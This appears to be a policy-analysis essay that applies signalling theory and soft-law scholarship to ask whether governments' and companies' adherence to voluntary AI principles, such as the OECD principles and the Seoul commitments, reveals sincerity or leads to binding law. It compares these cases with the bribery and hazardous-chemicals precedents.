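Cheap talk is the extreme case, in which making a statement has no direct downside for the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant called Sally. Her employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

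Most cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker whose interests partly coincide with the listener's. The speaker in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth, and communication becomes more informative as their interests converge. Farrell and Rabin explain that vagueness helps because Sally would always exaggerate slightly if she could claim an exact level of ability. If the employer recognises only a few broad levels, claiming the next one up may get her a job she couldn't handle, so she tells the truth.

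Governments that sign up to AI principles share some interests with the sponsors. A ministry that wants help drafting an AI law has good reason to tell the OECD so, or it will get the wrong help. But a government that mainly wants good publicity has every reason to say the same thing. Joining can therefore be believable as a broad statement, such as "we want to work with you on AI", but be very little help in predicting whether the government will legislate.

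Governments also speak to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest with the first. A government might like to promise strict rules to foreign partners and light rules to investors, but it can't easily do so if both hear the same statement. It can, however, choose a statement vague enough to please both, and the OECD principles are well suited to this purpose.

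Another objection to this theory is that people lie less than it predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk to each other did better than would have been possible if everyone had lied whenever it benefited them. Many officials probably also mean what they sign, at least when they sign it, but an observer still needs a way to identify the ones who don't.

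### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating "audience costs", which they will suffer later if they back down, typically because voters punish them.

A government that joins a voluntary text usually does very little to sink costs or tie its hands. It would sink costs by paying for a review of its AI policies before joining, and it would tie its hands by publicly promising to introduce an AI bill by a certain date.

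In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon admits that real leaders do not always behave this way. One possible reason is that the audience does not care enough. This seems especially likely with AI principles, which few voters have heard of.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the idea to promises that a state with very powerful AI might make about how it would use it. A record of restraint would make such promises more credible. But if AI made the state dominant, it might stop caring how other countries reacted, and international audience costs could become negligible for the state whose promises mattered most.

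### What the three kinds of joining cost

By these standards the Seoul commitments come closest to a costly signal, and the Friends Group is furthest from one.

| | OECD adherence | Friends Group | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A letter and usually a 15-day wait | A statement of support | Agreeing to the text, then writing and publishing a safety framework |
| Cost of breaking the promise | No penalty, and few promises clear enough to break | No penalty | Bad grades and bad press; possible fines in California for large developers that violate their own frameworks |
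| Benefit | Closer contact with the OECD, perhaps a seat in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and publicity | Courses, meetings, and contact with Japan and large AI companies | A reputation for safety and the goodwill of governments |
| Who is watching | The OECD, mainly through surveys and occasional reports | Japan and the other members | Watchdog groups, researchers, journalists and some regulators |

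Even for the Seoul companies, most of the burden comes after they have joined. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the promise to withhold dangerous models as "a strong pre-commitment", but a pre-commitment works by making it hard to change course, and a company can revise its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework sensibly or weakened it.

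They also suggest that public criticism works best where a company's reputation affects its hiring or its relations with regulators. That probably describes Anthropic and Google better than a company that sells mainly to customers who have never heard of the commitments.

### Has anyone paid for breaking a promise?

Neither the OECD nor Japan appears ever to have publicly criticised, demoted or removed a government for failing to follow an AI text it had joined. Both lists of participating governments have only grown, and a government that ignored every principle would still be listed.

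Outside groups have been much harder on companies. The Midas Project (2025), whose tracker gave six of the first 16 Seoul signatories an F, warned that companies could benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring without keeping those promises. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and xAI and Mistral both received failing grades overall, as did DeepSeek, which never joined the commitments. Signing did not protect xAI or Mistral from criticism, and Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised, ranked last, below DeepSeek.

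The host governments have been more lenient. The update log on the UK government's page for the Seoul commitments records no removals, so the eight signatories without a framework for severe risks are still listed alongside the twelve that wrote one.

Two of those eight joined late. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined. The deadline for publishing a framework was 10 February, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Both companies missed it. They may have expected extra time as newcomers. But if they had thought missing the deadline would do them much harm, they could have waited a few days to join.

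At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". That response would not have led companies to expect a penalty for breaking their commitments.

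### Four hard cases

**Saudi Arabia.** The second of the OECD's five AI principles calls for respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. There is little sign that Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, found these words hard to accept. Its adherence would be a strong signal if it had. The Saudi Gazette's report on the adherence does not mention democracy or human rights. It notes that the kingdom ranked third in the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, after the United States and the United Kingdom, and links its AI policy to Vision 2030, the national plan for economic reform.

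No OECD member seems to have objected either. The organisation takes democratic values more seriously when a country wants to become a member. Under the OECD's 2017 framework, the Secretary-General reports on a candidate's values using measures such as the World Justice Project's rule of law indicators, but Adherents do not go through this check.

The benefits to Saudi Arabia are easier to see. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) presented the kingdom's later entry into GPAI as a further step in its efforts to shape AI governance. Middle East AI News added that the kingdom hoped to attract high-quality investment. The kingdom's adherence is thus decent evidence that it wants influence and investors, but almost no evidence about its commitment to democratic values and little evidence about its future AI laws. The Saudi Gazette mentions a Personal Data Protection Law,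 but the kingdom had that law before it adhered.

Few governments have joined as many AI initiatives as Singapore. It has adhered to the OECD principles and belongs to both GPAI and the Friends Group. It was the only non-OECD country among the ten that agreed to the Seoul Declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, reproduces the text.

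An observer could easily read too much into a list like this. Suppose that 40% of states are sincere, and that all of them join each of three texts, along with 30% of insincere states. If each text draws its 30% independently and at random, a state that joins all three is sincere with a probability of 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30³), or about 96%. But if the same 30% join every text, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 69%, the same as after joining one. Governments that like international cooperation tend to join one text after another, so the lower figure is more realistic.

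Singapore has generally preferred voluntary frameworks for AI at home, and it uses the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to develop them. Under the group's 2026 plan, Singapore will invite other members to suggest case studies for its own framework on AI agents. Its membership is good evidence that it sincerely believes in voluntary rules, but not that it plans to adopt binding ones.

Suppose that the government of Maravia adheres a month before an election it expects to lose. It gets the publicity now, and its successor has to deal with any later embarrassment. In the example above, an insincere state gains 10 and loses 14 by joining. If 2 of the 14 are lost immediately and the other 12 after the election, the outgoing government gains 10 and loses only 2, so it joins. All the other governments in its position do the same, so adherence no longer distinguishes sincere governments from insincere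 ones.

An outgoing government might sincerely hope to commit its successor. A treaty could do that, but a Recommendation is not binding, so the useful evidence comes later, when the new government either continues the work or quietly drops it.

A state that already does everything in the text can join without changing its policies. If the text had real requirements, joining would still be a useful signal of those policies to outsiders, because it would be this easy only for states that already met the requirements.

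Some actors comply with a promise only because it does not apply to them. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 companies full marks on the White House commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, but many of them had no models that produced either. Similarly, a country without AI developers can easily support a code of conduct for developers.

In that study, the date of joining was more informative than joining itself. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the next eight averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better.

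### Cheap now, expensive later

Supporters of voluntary texts can reply that a promise may become harder to break over time. A court may cite it, an opposition party may quote it in parliament, or a trading partner may bring it up in negotiations. Something similar has already happened in California, where the state can now fine the largest developers for violating safety frameworks that began as voluntary promises.

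Whether joining is evidence of sincerity depends on what joiners expect to happen later. Suppose an insincere state gains 10 from joining, loses 2 immediately, and loses another 20 if somebody later holds it to its promise. It will stay out only if it thinks the chance of being held to the promise is above 40%. If it expects nobody to notice when it breaks the promise, it will join, and outsiders will learn nothing from its decision.

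A promise that reveals little about an adherent's intentions can still change its conduct later, perhaps more than the adherent expected. This possibility supports the claim that joining leads to binding commitments more than the claim that joining reveals intentions. It also gives cautious governments and companies a reason to promise less, or in vaguer terms.

Another reply is that the sponsors wanted entry to be easy. In its 2017 framework, the OECD wrote that it did not aim for universal membership but did want its standards "applied and implemented on a global scale". Making the process less demanding for Adherents than for members fits that aim well. If the purpose is to spread a common vocabulary, it makes little sense to turn governments away because they might not be sincere.

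This is a fair defence of easy entry, but it does not justify using the number of joiners as proof of commitment, as officials are often tempted to do. The easier it is to join, the weaker that number is as evidence of any joiner's commitment.

### How to make joining more informative

The burden of joining can also be too heavy. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, models this problem for organisations that can punish members for breaking their promises, but not severely enough to deter all of them. If the burden is light, unreliable states join along with reliable ones. If it is very heavy, even reliable states stay away. It separates the two only when it is greater than what an unreliable state would gain by joining and then breaking its word, but less than what a reliable state would gain from cooperation.

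A prior review would be the most direct way to make joining more demanding. The OECD already requires one for its investment declaration, and either the applicant or a third party pays for it. For AI, a review could check which ministry is in charge, which laws already apply and what the government plans to do next.

Reviewing applicants could make the group much smaller. In the example, a review that kept out every insincere state would cut the group from 100 members to 40. If it also added 7 to the costs of ten sincere states with small ministries, they would face a total cost of 11 for a benefit of 10, and only 30 members would remain. This is a serious risk because, even without any review, the OECD's AI Principles have only ten Adherents (nine countries and the EU) from outside its membership after seven years. Outside funding for poorer applicants would reduce the risk, as long as the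 money covered the review and was not an extra reward for joining.

**Published assessments** would give governments more to lose by breaking the promise. One model is the OECD's forum on tax transparency, whose members must commit to a standard, take part in peer reviews and contribute to the budget. A similar arrangement for AI could name the Adherents that had done nothing. Some governments would stay out for fear of a bad report, including some that might have improved with help. Assessors would also have to avoid penalising countries for poor paperwork, since a small administration may do more than it publishes.

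Companies could make assessment easier by publishing a log of changes to their safety frameworks, with reasons. This would hardly reduce the number of companies that join, because a company that keeps its promises has little to hide.

A **deadline for the next step** is the change with the best evidence. Before February 2025, the companies on the Seoul list looked much alike. The deadline then showed which of them had written a framework, so publication was a better signal than the signature. Wang and colleagues want progress reports from companies and suggest six months as a possible deadline. Governments could have a year to say which existing laws apply to AI and whether they plan new ones.

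A deadline alone need not reduce the number of joiners, as MiniMax and 01.AI showed, but enforcing it would. If the hosts removed every Seoul signatory without a framework for severe risks, the list would shrink from 20 companies to 12. Under a strict reading of the deadline, the hosts would have removed two of the three Chinese companies within days of their announcement.

Sponsors could avoid much of this trade-off by keeping two lists. Any government could join the first by letter, as now, and move to the second after passing a review or meeting a deadline. The group would stay as wide as before, and the second list would show which governments had done more than join. Governments that joined to look responsible would probably object to being publicly left on the first list, and some of them, as members of the OECD or the Friends Group, would have a say in whether to create the second.

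## The argument that soft adherence leads to obligations

A government that joins a voluntary text with no plan to accept binding rules may still end up accepting them. The argument that joining makes this more likely has four premises:

1. Joining changes something inside the state, such as its vocabulary, its officials' contacts, its institutions or what people at home expect of it.
2. Those changes make binding rules cheaper to adopt or increase the demand for them.
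3. A binding agreement exists that the state is eligible to join.
4. The state would not have joined that agreement otherwise.

All four premises have to hold in the same case, though the argument can also work without premise 3 for a domestic statute, which needs no treaty. Premises 1 and 2 concern how joining could lead to law, and premise 4 makes joining a cause of that law.

### What scholars of soft law expect

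Many lawyers call non-binding norms such as the OECD's AI Principles soft law, and treaties in force hard law. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat the difference as a matter of degree. As Shaffer and Pollack explain in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), Abbott and Snidal look at how far an arrangement binds states, how precise its rules are, and whether a third party such as a court can interpret them. They class an arrangement as soft if it is weak in any of these respects, and the OECD Recommendation is weak in all three.

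Abbott and Snidal describe three paths to closer cooperation. States can begin with a general treaty and add detail, begin with a small group and add members, or begin with a non-binding text and follow it with a binding one. Only the third is at issue here. The list of Adherents to the OECD's AI Principles has grown since 2019, but the Principles are no more binding than they were, so the growth is not progress along that path. Abbott and Snidal also write that soft law is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization" but is often "preferable on its own terms".

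Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates an agreement's legal form from its substance. An agreement is either binding or not. Separately, it can require states to change a little or a lot, which Raustiala calls its depth, and states can be monitored more or less closely. One of Raustiala's examples is a 2002 treaty on nuclear weapons between the United States and Russia, which the White House described as codifying cuts that the two presidents had already announced. A treaty can therefore be fully binding and still require little that its parties weren't already planning.

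A government could move from adhering to the OECD's AI principles to joining a shallow AI treaty without changing any policy. It would have a new legal duty, so the claim that adherence leads to binding commitments could be true, but people who hoped for stricter control of AI would have gained very little.

Shaffer and Pollack agree that soft law can be a step toward hard law, but mainly where powerful states want roughly the same thing. When those states disagree about who should bear the burdens, and have several forums to choose from, they may use one kind of law to weaken the other.

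### Does joining change a government?

Constructivist scholars think that states form their interests partly by dealing with one another. Shaffer and Pollack summarize David Trubek and colleagues as arguing that peer review, benchmarking and exchanges of good practice build trust and shared ideas. Voluntary standards can become binding rules once governments are less uncertain and agree on more.

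Adherence to the AI Principles brings only a little of this contact. Governments can get much of it without adhering, since the OECD's policy survey and the Global Partnership on AI both include non-Adherents. This is a problem for premise 1, because if officials from Adherent and non-Adherent governments fill in the same survey and attend the same meetings, adherence can't explain much of what they learn there.

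Supporters can reply that adherence gives officials an argument to use inside their own government. A civil servant who wants money for an AI unit can point out that the minister has promised the OECD to implement the principles. This is plausible, and there would be evidence of it in budget requests or cabinet papers. The OECD reports that the principles influenced policy in some countries. For example, Israel and the United Kingdom reflected them in their own cross-sector principles, and Japan referred to them in work for its AI Strategy Council. But all three are OECD members, so these cases show that premise 1 can be true of governments that agreed the text. They are weaker evidence about governments that accepted it later.

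### Do the changes make law more likely?

According to Abbott and Snidal, states turn to soft law when a binding deal would be hard to reach, for example because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the issue is politically charged, or a parliament is unlikely to ratify. An earlier voluntary text can reduce some of these difficulties. If governments already share a definition of AI, they have one less thing to negotiate, and a few years of experience may show them which rules are practical.

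Soft adherence has much less influence on parliaments. Canada belongs to the OECD, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, so few countries have had more contact with voluntary AI texts. Yet its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued, as Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) report in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. They saw signs of a possible new bill on trust and data privacy but thought the old one unlikely to return in the same form.

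Experience with voluntary rules can also convince officials that they don't need binding ones. Singapore's continuing preference for voluntary frameworks may be an example. Some Adherents, however, told the OECD that regulation would also be necessary. They may have learned this by trying to apply the principles, or they may have already thought so.

Premise 2 is easier to assess through specific mechanisms, such as digital trade agreements, which can bring AI principles into a treaty on another subject. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020. Its article on AI commits them to endeavour to promote frameworks for trustworthy AI and to consider internationally recognised principles in doing so. In Raustiala's terms, this is binding in form but very shallow in substance, since a government would break it only by making no effort at all. It is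 also weak evidence that adherence leads to obligations. Singapore is an Adherent from outside the OECD, but its two partners were already OECD members and could have brought the principles into the talks.

Domestic groups could create demand for binding law by quoting their government's promises back to it. Lawyers and campaigners use both hard and soft law in this way, and *Exploring the Relationship between Hard and Soft International Law and Social Change* (Bradlow and Hunter, 2020) introduces a book about how they choose between the two. In the classic case, dissidents in the Soviet bloc in the 1970s demanded rights that their governments had accepted in the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding text. The Center for AI and Digital Policy did something similar in AI when it called for G7 leaders to make the Hiroshima principles enforceable, but it was addressing the governments that wrote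 the text. A better test would be a group in Egypt or Peru using the OECD principles to demand a statute from its own government.

Training can make laws easier to produce by giving a ministry people who know how to draft them. Japan's 2026 visit programme for AI officials is a documented case, but it included Brazil, which is not in the Friends Group, so a government can benefit without joining. Trained officials can draft a voluntary code as well as a bill, so training makes binding rules easier to write but doesn't give a government a reason to adopt them.

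### Is there anything binding to join?

Until recently, premise 3 was false for AI in general. Governments had many AI principles to support, but even a ministry that had learned everything it could from the OECD text could not ratify a treaty devoted to AI, because none existed.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, adopted on 17 May 2024, answers that objection for eligible states. For other states, the argument depends on a domestic statute or a future treaty.

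A state could also become bound through customary international law, without joining anything new. Custom arises when states act consistently because they believe the law requires it. Raustiala notes that non-binding pledges have sometimes been evidence of that belief. The AI Principles are a poor basis for custom, however, because a government that "considers" investing in research has not shown that it believes the law requires it to invest.

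Courts offer a more realistic route. Shaffer and Pollack point out that a non-binding text can influence how a judge reads a binding one. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add that an international tribunal's ruling formally binds only the parties to the dispute, but its interpretation can affect every state subject to the same rule, whether or not that state agreed to it. If a court used the OECD principles to interpret an existing human rights treaty, parties to the treaty could face new expectations about AI. These would apply to Adherents and non-Adherents alike, so they would be evidence that soft law matters, but not that adherence has any effect of its own.

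### Would the state have accepted the duty anyway?

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because governments that like AI rules may join both the voluntary text and the treaty. Another reason for doubt is Raustiala's point that states are more likely to take part in an agreement the less it requires them to change. The first Adherents to ratify an AI treaty would then tend to be those that needed the least persuading.

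Adherence is also clearly not necessary. A legal commentary, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists Uruguay among the treaty's early signatories. Uruguay is not an OECD member and has not adhered to the OECD's AI Principles.

A defender can reply that adhering may change when a state accepts a duty, even if the state would have accepted it eventually. Suppose that Maravia would have ratified a treaty in 2033 but ratifies in 2029 because of a unit it set up after adhering. Adherence then affects whether Maravia has ratified by 2030, but not whether it has ratified by 2035. The reply is reasonable because four extra years of legal protection have value, but anyone who makes it should choose the period before looking at the results. Older voluntary texts in other fields provide better evidence on this premise because they have had more time to produce such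 effects.

### How the OECD's definition of AI became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best-documented case of wording from a voluntary AI text being adopted in binding texts. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set.

The European Parliament stayed close to this wording in its position of 14 June 2023 on the EU AI Act. *Defining AI Systems* (Karathanasis, 2023) compares the two texts and notes that the Parliament also wanted the Act to align "closely" with the work of international organisations. On 8 November 2023, while talks between the EU's institutions were stalled, the OECD revised its definition. Two days later, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) relayed a report that the new version would inform the AI Act's definition.

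The Council of Europe's negotiators also had time to use the OECD's updated definition, because the draft convention that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December still had a third and final reading ahead. By April 2024 the OECD was reporting that both the AI Act and the convention had adopted the definition.

The table compares the main wording of each text.

| | OECD, 2019 | European Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
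|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What the system does | "makes" outputs | "generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as OECD, 2023 | Same as OECD, 2023 |
| Outputs named | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same three | Adds "content" | Adds "content" | Adds "content" |
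| Environments affected | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Effect on them | "influencing" | "influence" | "can influence" | "can influence" | "may influence" |

The OECD and lawmakers borrowed from each other's definitions. The terms "explicit or implicit", "generate outputs" and "physical" were in the Parliament's text five months before they were in the OECD's. The OECD gave alignment with other international processes as one reason for replacing "real" with "physical".

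Still, some of the words almost certainly came from the OECD. Karathanasis identifies "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness" as absent from the Parliament's definition and new in the OECD's. All four ideas then appeared in the AI Act. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the principles cover generative AI, which produces text, images and video. It added "adaptiveness" because some systems keep changing after release.

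The AI Act differs slightly from the OECD text, which says in a separate sentence that systems vary in their autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU moved both into the definition itself and wrote that a system "may exhibit" adaptiveness, so a system that never changes after release can still fall under the Act. The main sentence of the convention's definition differs from the OECD's by one word, using "may" where the OECD uses "can".

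In *Recital 12* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's introductory explanation, the EU's legislators wrote that the definition of an AI system should be "closely aligned" with international organisations' work, for the sake of legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance. The wording seems to have lasted. When the EU later amended the Act's list of definitions, the changes began with the fourteenth, well after the definition of an AI system.

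So a voluntary text shaped binding law within months. But most of the governments involved were already OECD members, so to a large extent the same governments were writing the same words in different organisations. At the time, 22 of the EU's 27 countries belonged to the OECD, as did 27 of the Council of Europe's 46.

Neither the remaining countries nor the EU had to adhere to the AI Principles before they were given or offered the OECD's definition. Of the five EU members outside the OECD, Malta and Romania had adhered by the end of 2023, while Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus had not. The AI Act gives all five the same definition. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the OECD, only Malta, Romania and Ukraine had adhered, yet the convention offers the other 16 the same wording. The EU adhered only in May 2024, after its negotiators had used the OECD's definition.

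The case could still support the argument about non-members. Argentina and Peru had both adhered before they helped draft the convention, and officials who already used the OECD's vocabulary may have found the text easier to accept. Minutes or interviews showing this would be evidence for premises 1 and 2. So would a Brazilian or Egyptian statute that used the OECD's wording, if its drafters said they chose it because their government had adhered.

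A shared definition also does not create a shared obligation, because it only determines which systems a law covers. The AI Act's duties are in other articles, and the OECD text contains nothing like the Act's fines.

### When soft law replaces hard law

The opposite argument is that joining a voluntary text makes binding rules less likely. Shaffer and Pollack object to the usual view of soft law as either an alternative or a helpful complement to hard law. In *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2010), they argue that states also deliberately use new soft law to undermine existing rules, most of them hard law.

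**Relieving pressure for a statute** is the simplest way this could happen with AI. A minister who faces calls for a law can answer that the country has already joined the OECD principles. Suppose that Maravia has a 30% chance of passing an AI statute if it stays out. If it joins and campaigners keep up the pressure, better drafting and foreign contacts raise the chance to 40%. If the government instead uses its adherence to quiet them, the chance falls to 15%. Where *q* is the probability that it does so, the overall chance is

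0.40(1 − *q*) + 0.15*q* = 0.40 − 0.25*q*.

Joining then helps only if *q* is below 40%. Both arguments can be right about how governments behave, and whether joining helps depends on which effect is larger. The numbers are invented, but they show why an example of a helpful workshop or an evasive minister is weak evidence of whether joining helps overall.

This kind of relief may not last, since California legislated despite the Seoul promises. Adherence is also a weak excuse for a government to give voters, because so few of them have heard of the principles, though it might satisfy a foreign partner or a parliamentary committee.

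A government that wants to look active can choose the forum whose text requires the least, and this is easier in AI than in most fields. Natorski cites a United Nations advisory body that counted "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" on AI, while only a few states take part continuously in the main international efforts. Natorski also finds that governments keep the decisive role in negotiating and carrying out soft commitments, even when companies and campaigners are involved.

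The membership lists only partly support the view that governments choose light commitments to avoid stricter forums. Several Southeast Asian governments joined the Friends Group but did not adhere to the OECD principles, which fits this view, but Japan's recruiting explains the pattern at least as well. Singapore does not fit it, since it joins nearly everything, including the stricter forums.

Shaffer and Pollack expect the worst conflicts where powerful states disagree about costs and can take their case to different organisations. Their main example is the US–EU dispute over genetically modified foods, in which each side used hard and soft law to limit the other's influence. In later work on international security (2011), they found that soft-law statements on humanitarian intervention had obscured long-standing rules on the use of force.

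The original OECD principles can't have been meant to undermine an AI treaty or the EU AI Act, because neither existed in 2019. But a group of governments that disliked the EU's rules could promote a newer, looser set of principles and present them as the international standard. Shaffer and Pollack expect states to use soft law this way when they lack the support or the certainty to write a rival treaty.

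**Locking in a low standard** is a risk even when nobody intends it. According to Faveri and colleagues, new AI rules may improve on the old ones but add to the confusion, while copying existing rules keeps things simple but entrenches them. The OECD's definition of AI spread partly because EU legislators wanted to avoid divergence. The same motive could lead treaty drafters to copy the OECD's qualifier "as appropriate" along with its vocabulary. The AI article in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement is an example of binding law with similarly weak wording. The AI Act is a counterexample, since the EU adopted the OECD's definition but wrote its own, much stricter duties.

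Soft law can sometimes replace hard law without loss, though. Its defenders argue that states can promise more when they don't have to worry about enforcement. The Seoul promise to withhold dangerous models gives this argument some support, since it went further than the American state laws that followed. A demanding voluntary promise that companies keep could do more good than a statute that requires little. Shaffer and Pollack quote Raustiala's distinction between compliance and effectiveness. A state complies if its conduct matches the rule, but the rule is effective only if it caused that conduct.

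The argument that adherence leads to law also contains a tension, because adherence may be most likely to have that effect when few governments expect it to. Shaffer and Pollack observe that when states link soft law to hard law, they bargain over the soft text more strategically, and it loses some of its flexibility. If governments came to believe that adhering to AI principles usually led to legal duties, some would refuse to join and others would insist on vaguer wording.

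### Evidence that would favour each side

The two arguments predict different things, at least where a government has a realistic chance to adopt binding rules.

| Where to look | Favours the argument that joining leads to law | Favours the argument that soft law replaces law |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting papers and parliamentary debates | Officials or legislators cite adherence as a reason to regulate | Ministers cite adherence as a reason to drop or delay a bill |
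| Similar countries that did and did not join | Joiners adopt binding rules sooner | Joiners adopt them later |
| Invitations to join a treaty | Joiners ratify, and credit work that began after they adhered | Joiners decline and point to their voluntary commitments |
| Wording of later rules | Specific duties replace verbs such as "consider" | The same loose verbs reappear in binding form |

The comparison between similar countries deserves the most weight, because ministers who have already decided can cite adherence to support either course. If the comparison shows no difference, that would count against both arguments, unless the two effects cancelled out. It would also fit the view that joining demands little of a country and has little effect.

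## What happened to voluntary instruments in other fields

Voluntary texts on foreign bribery and on trade in hazardous chemicals each led to a treaty within ten years. A voluntary text on forests that governments adopted in 1992 has not led to one. These cases are old enough to show how a voluntary text can become law. Researchers have also had time to test whether accepting an obligation changes how states behave, or whether they would have behaved the same way anyway.

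### Foreign bribery

Until the late 1990s, most rich countries treated bribes to foreign officials as a legitimate business expense, according to *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention 1997-2017*. The United States had banned such bribes in the late 1970s, and American companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. The US government therefore wanted other exporting countries to adopt the same ban. It focused on the OECD because America's main economic partners and competitors were members, as FindLaw's *Bribery in International Business Transactions* explains.

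The first result, the OECD's May 1994 *Recommendation of the Council on Bribery in International Business Transactions*, was not binding. Members agreed to take "concrete and meaningful steps" against foreign bribery but could choose the steps themselves, from changes in criminal law to stricter accounting rules. At the time, only a few members had laws specifically against bribing foreign officials. But the OECD provided for a working group to review members' actions regularly and promised to revisit the text within three years.

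Members then made the promise more specific:

- In April 1996, the OECD recommended that members stop letting companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes.
- In May 1996, ministers committed to making foreign bribery a crime and asked for proposals on how to do so.
- In May 1997, they approved a revised Recommendation with a list of common elements for the new laws.
- Between July and November 1997, negotiators used that list to write the Anti-Bribery Convention.

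The voluntary stage helped governments find out what they could agree on despite their different legal systems. For example, some countries do not hold companies criminally liable, so the Convention lets them use other penalties, such as fines. The negotiators also made sure that countries that ratified early would not bind their own companies while most competitors remained free to pay bribes. The treaty would normally take effect only after five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports, had ratified it.

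On 17 December 1997, 33 countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. They were 28 of the 29 OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Chile and Slovakia. Australia joined later. The OECD's 1994 Recommendation on bribery had appealed to non-members to "take full account" of it but had not invited them to adhere, so the five non-members went straight to a treaty. This is a good example of soft law becoming hard law, but not of non-member adherence leading to a binding commitment.

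Countries that had accepted the Recommendation in 1994 were only slightly quicker to ratify. The table groups the first 34 countries to join, using dates from the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention on combating bribery of foreign public officials in international business transactions*).

| | Countries | Ratified by the end of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD members in May 1994 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
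| Joined the OECD in 1995 or 1996 | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Non-members in 1997 | 5 | 2 (40%) |

These differences are very weak evidence that early acceptance mattered, because one more ratification among the four newer members would have put them well ahead. Ratification was also slower than the United States, the Convention's main sponsor, expected. The State Department's *Battling International Bribery* (1999) predicted that most of the 19 countries that had not yet ratified would do so by the end of that year, but only three did. Ireland, the last, ratified in September 2003.

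Some countries that ratified the OECD's anti-bribery convention early were slow to change their laws. The United Kingdom ratified in December 1998, but its implementing legislation did not take effect until February 2002, according to the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (2024). Brazil, Chile and Turkey also ratified more than a year before their laws were in force.

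Enforcement has been weaker still. When the Convention had 41 parties, the campaign group Transparency International found active enforcement in only four and little or none in 20, Compliance Week reported. A voluntary text can lead to a treaty, and then to national laws, under which prosecutors bring few cases.

Twelve more countries have joined the Convention since the first 34. All except South Africa have at some point been OECD members or candidates. The OECD counts progress towards joining the Convention as evidence that a country is ready for accession talks, so the wish to join the OECD probably explains much of this growth.

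### Hazardous chemicals

In the 1970s and 1980s, companies could export pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries with little ability to assess the risks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) responded in 1985 with a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides, which Hough links to the Bhopal chemical disaster in India the year before. In 1987, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) added guidelines on trade in chemicals.

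Two years later, the agencies introduced a voluntary procedure called prior informed consent. An importing government received information about a listed chemical and decided whether to accept shipments, and exporting countries were supposed to respect its decision. According to Reynolds, both rich and poor countries welcomed the idea.

By 1992, governments and environmental groups had concluded that controls on some chemicals should be mandatory, as FAO's *Protecting human health and the environment* (2008) recounts. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that year, governments called for a binding version of the voluntary prior informed consent procedure by 2000. The talks ran from March 1996 to March 1998, according to the Rotterdam Convention secretariat's history, and governments adopted the treaty in Rotterdam that September, two years ahead of the deadline.

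Importing countries had the most to gain, while exporters had to give up little. FAO stresses in its guide to the treaty that listing a chemical is not a recommendation to ban it. Each importing country makes its own decision, and exporting countries must make sure their companies comply with it.

Much of the treaty's practical work was also done in advance under the voluntary procedure. A joint group of experts met eight times and agreed on 27 chemicals, which became the treaty's first list. Between the treaty's adoption and its entry into force, governments continued the procedure voluntarily under the new rules and identified 15 more chemicals. Officials had been carrying out most of the duties for years before they became binding.

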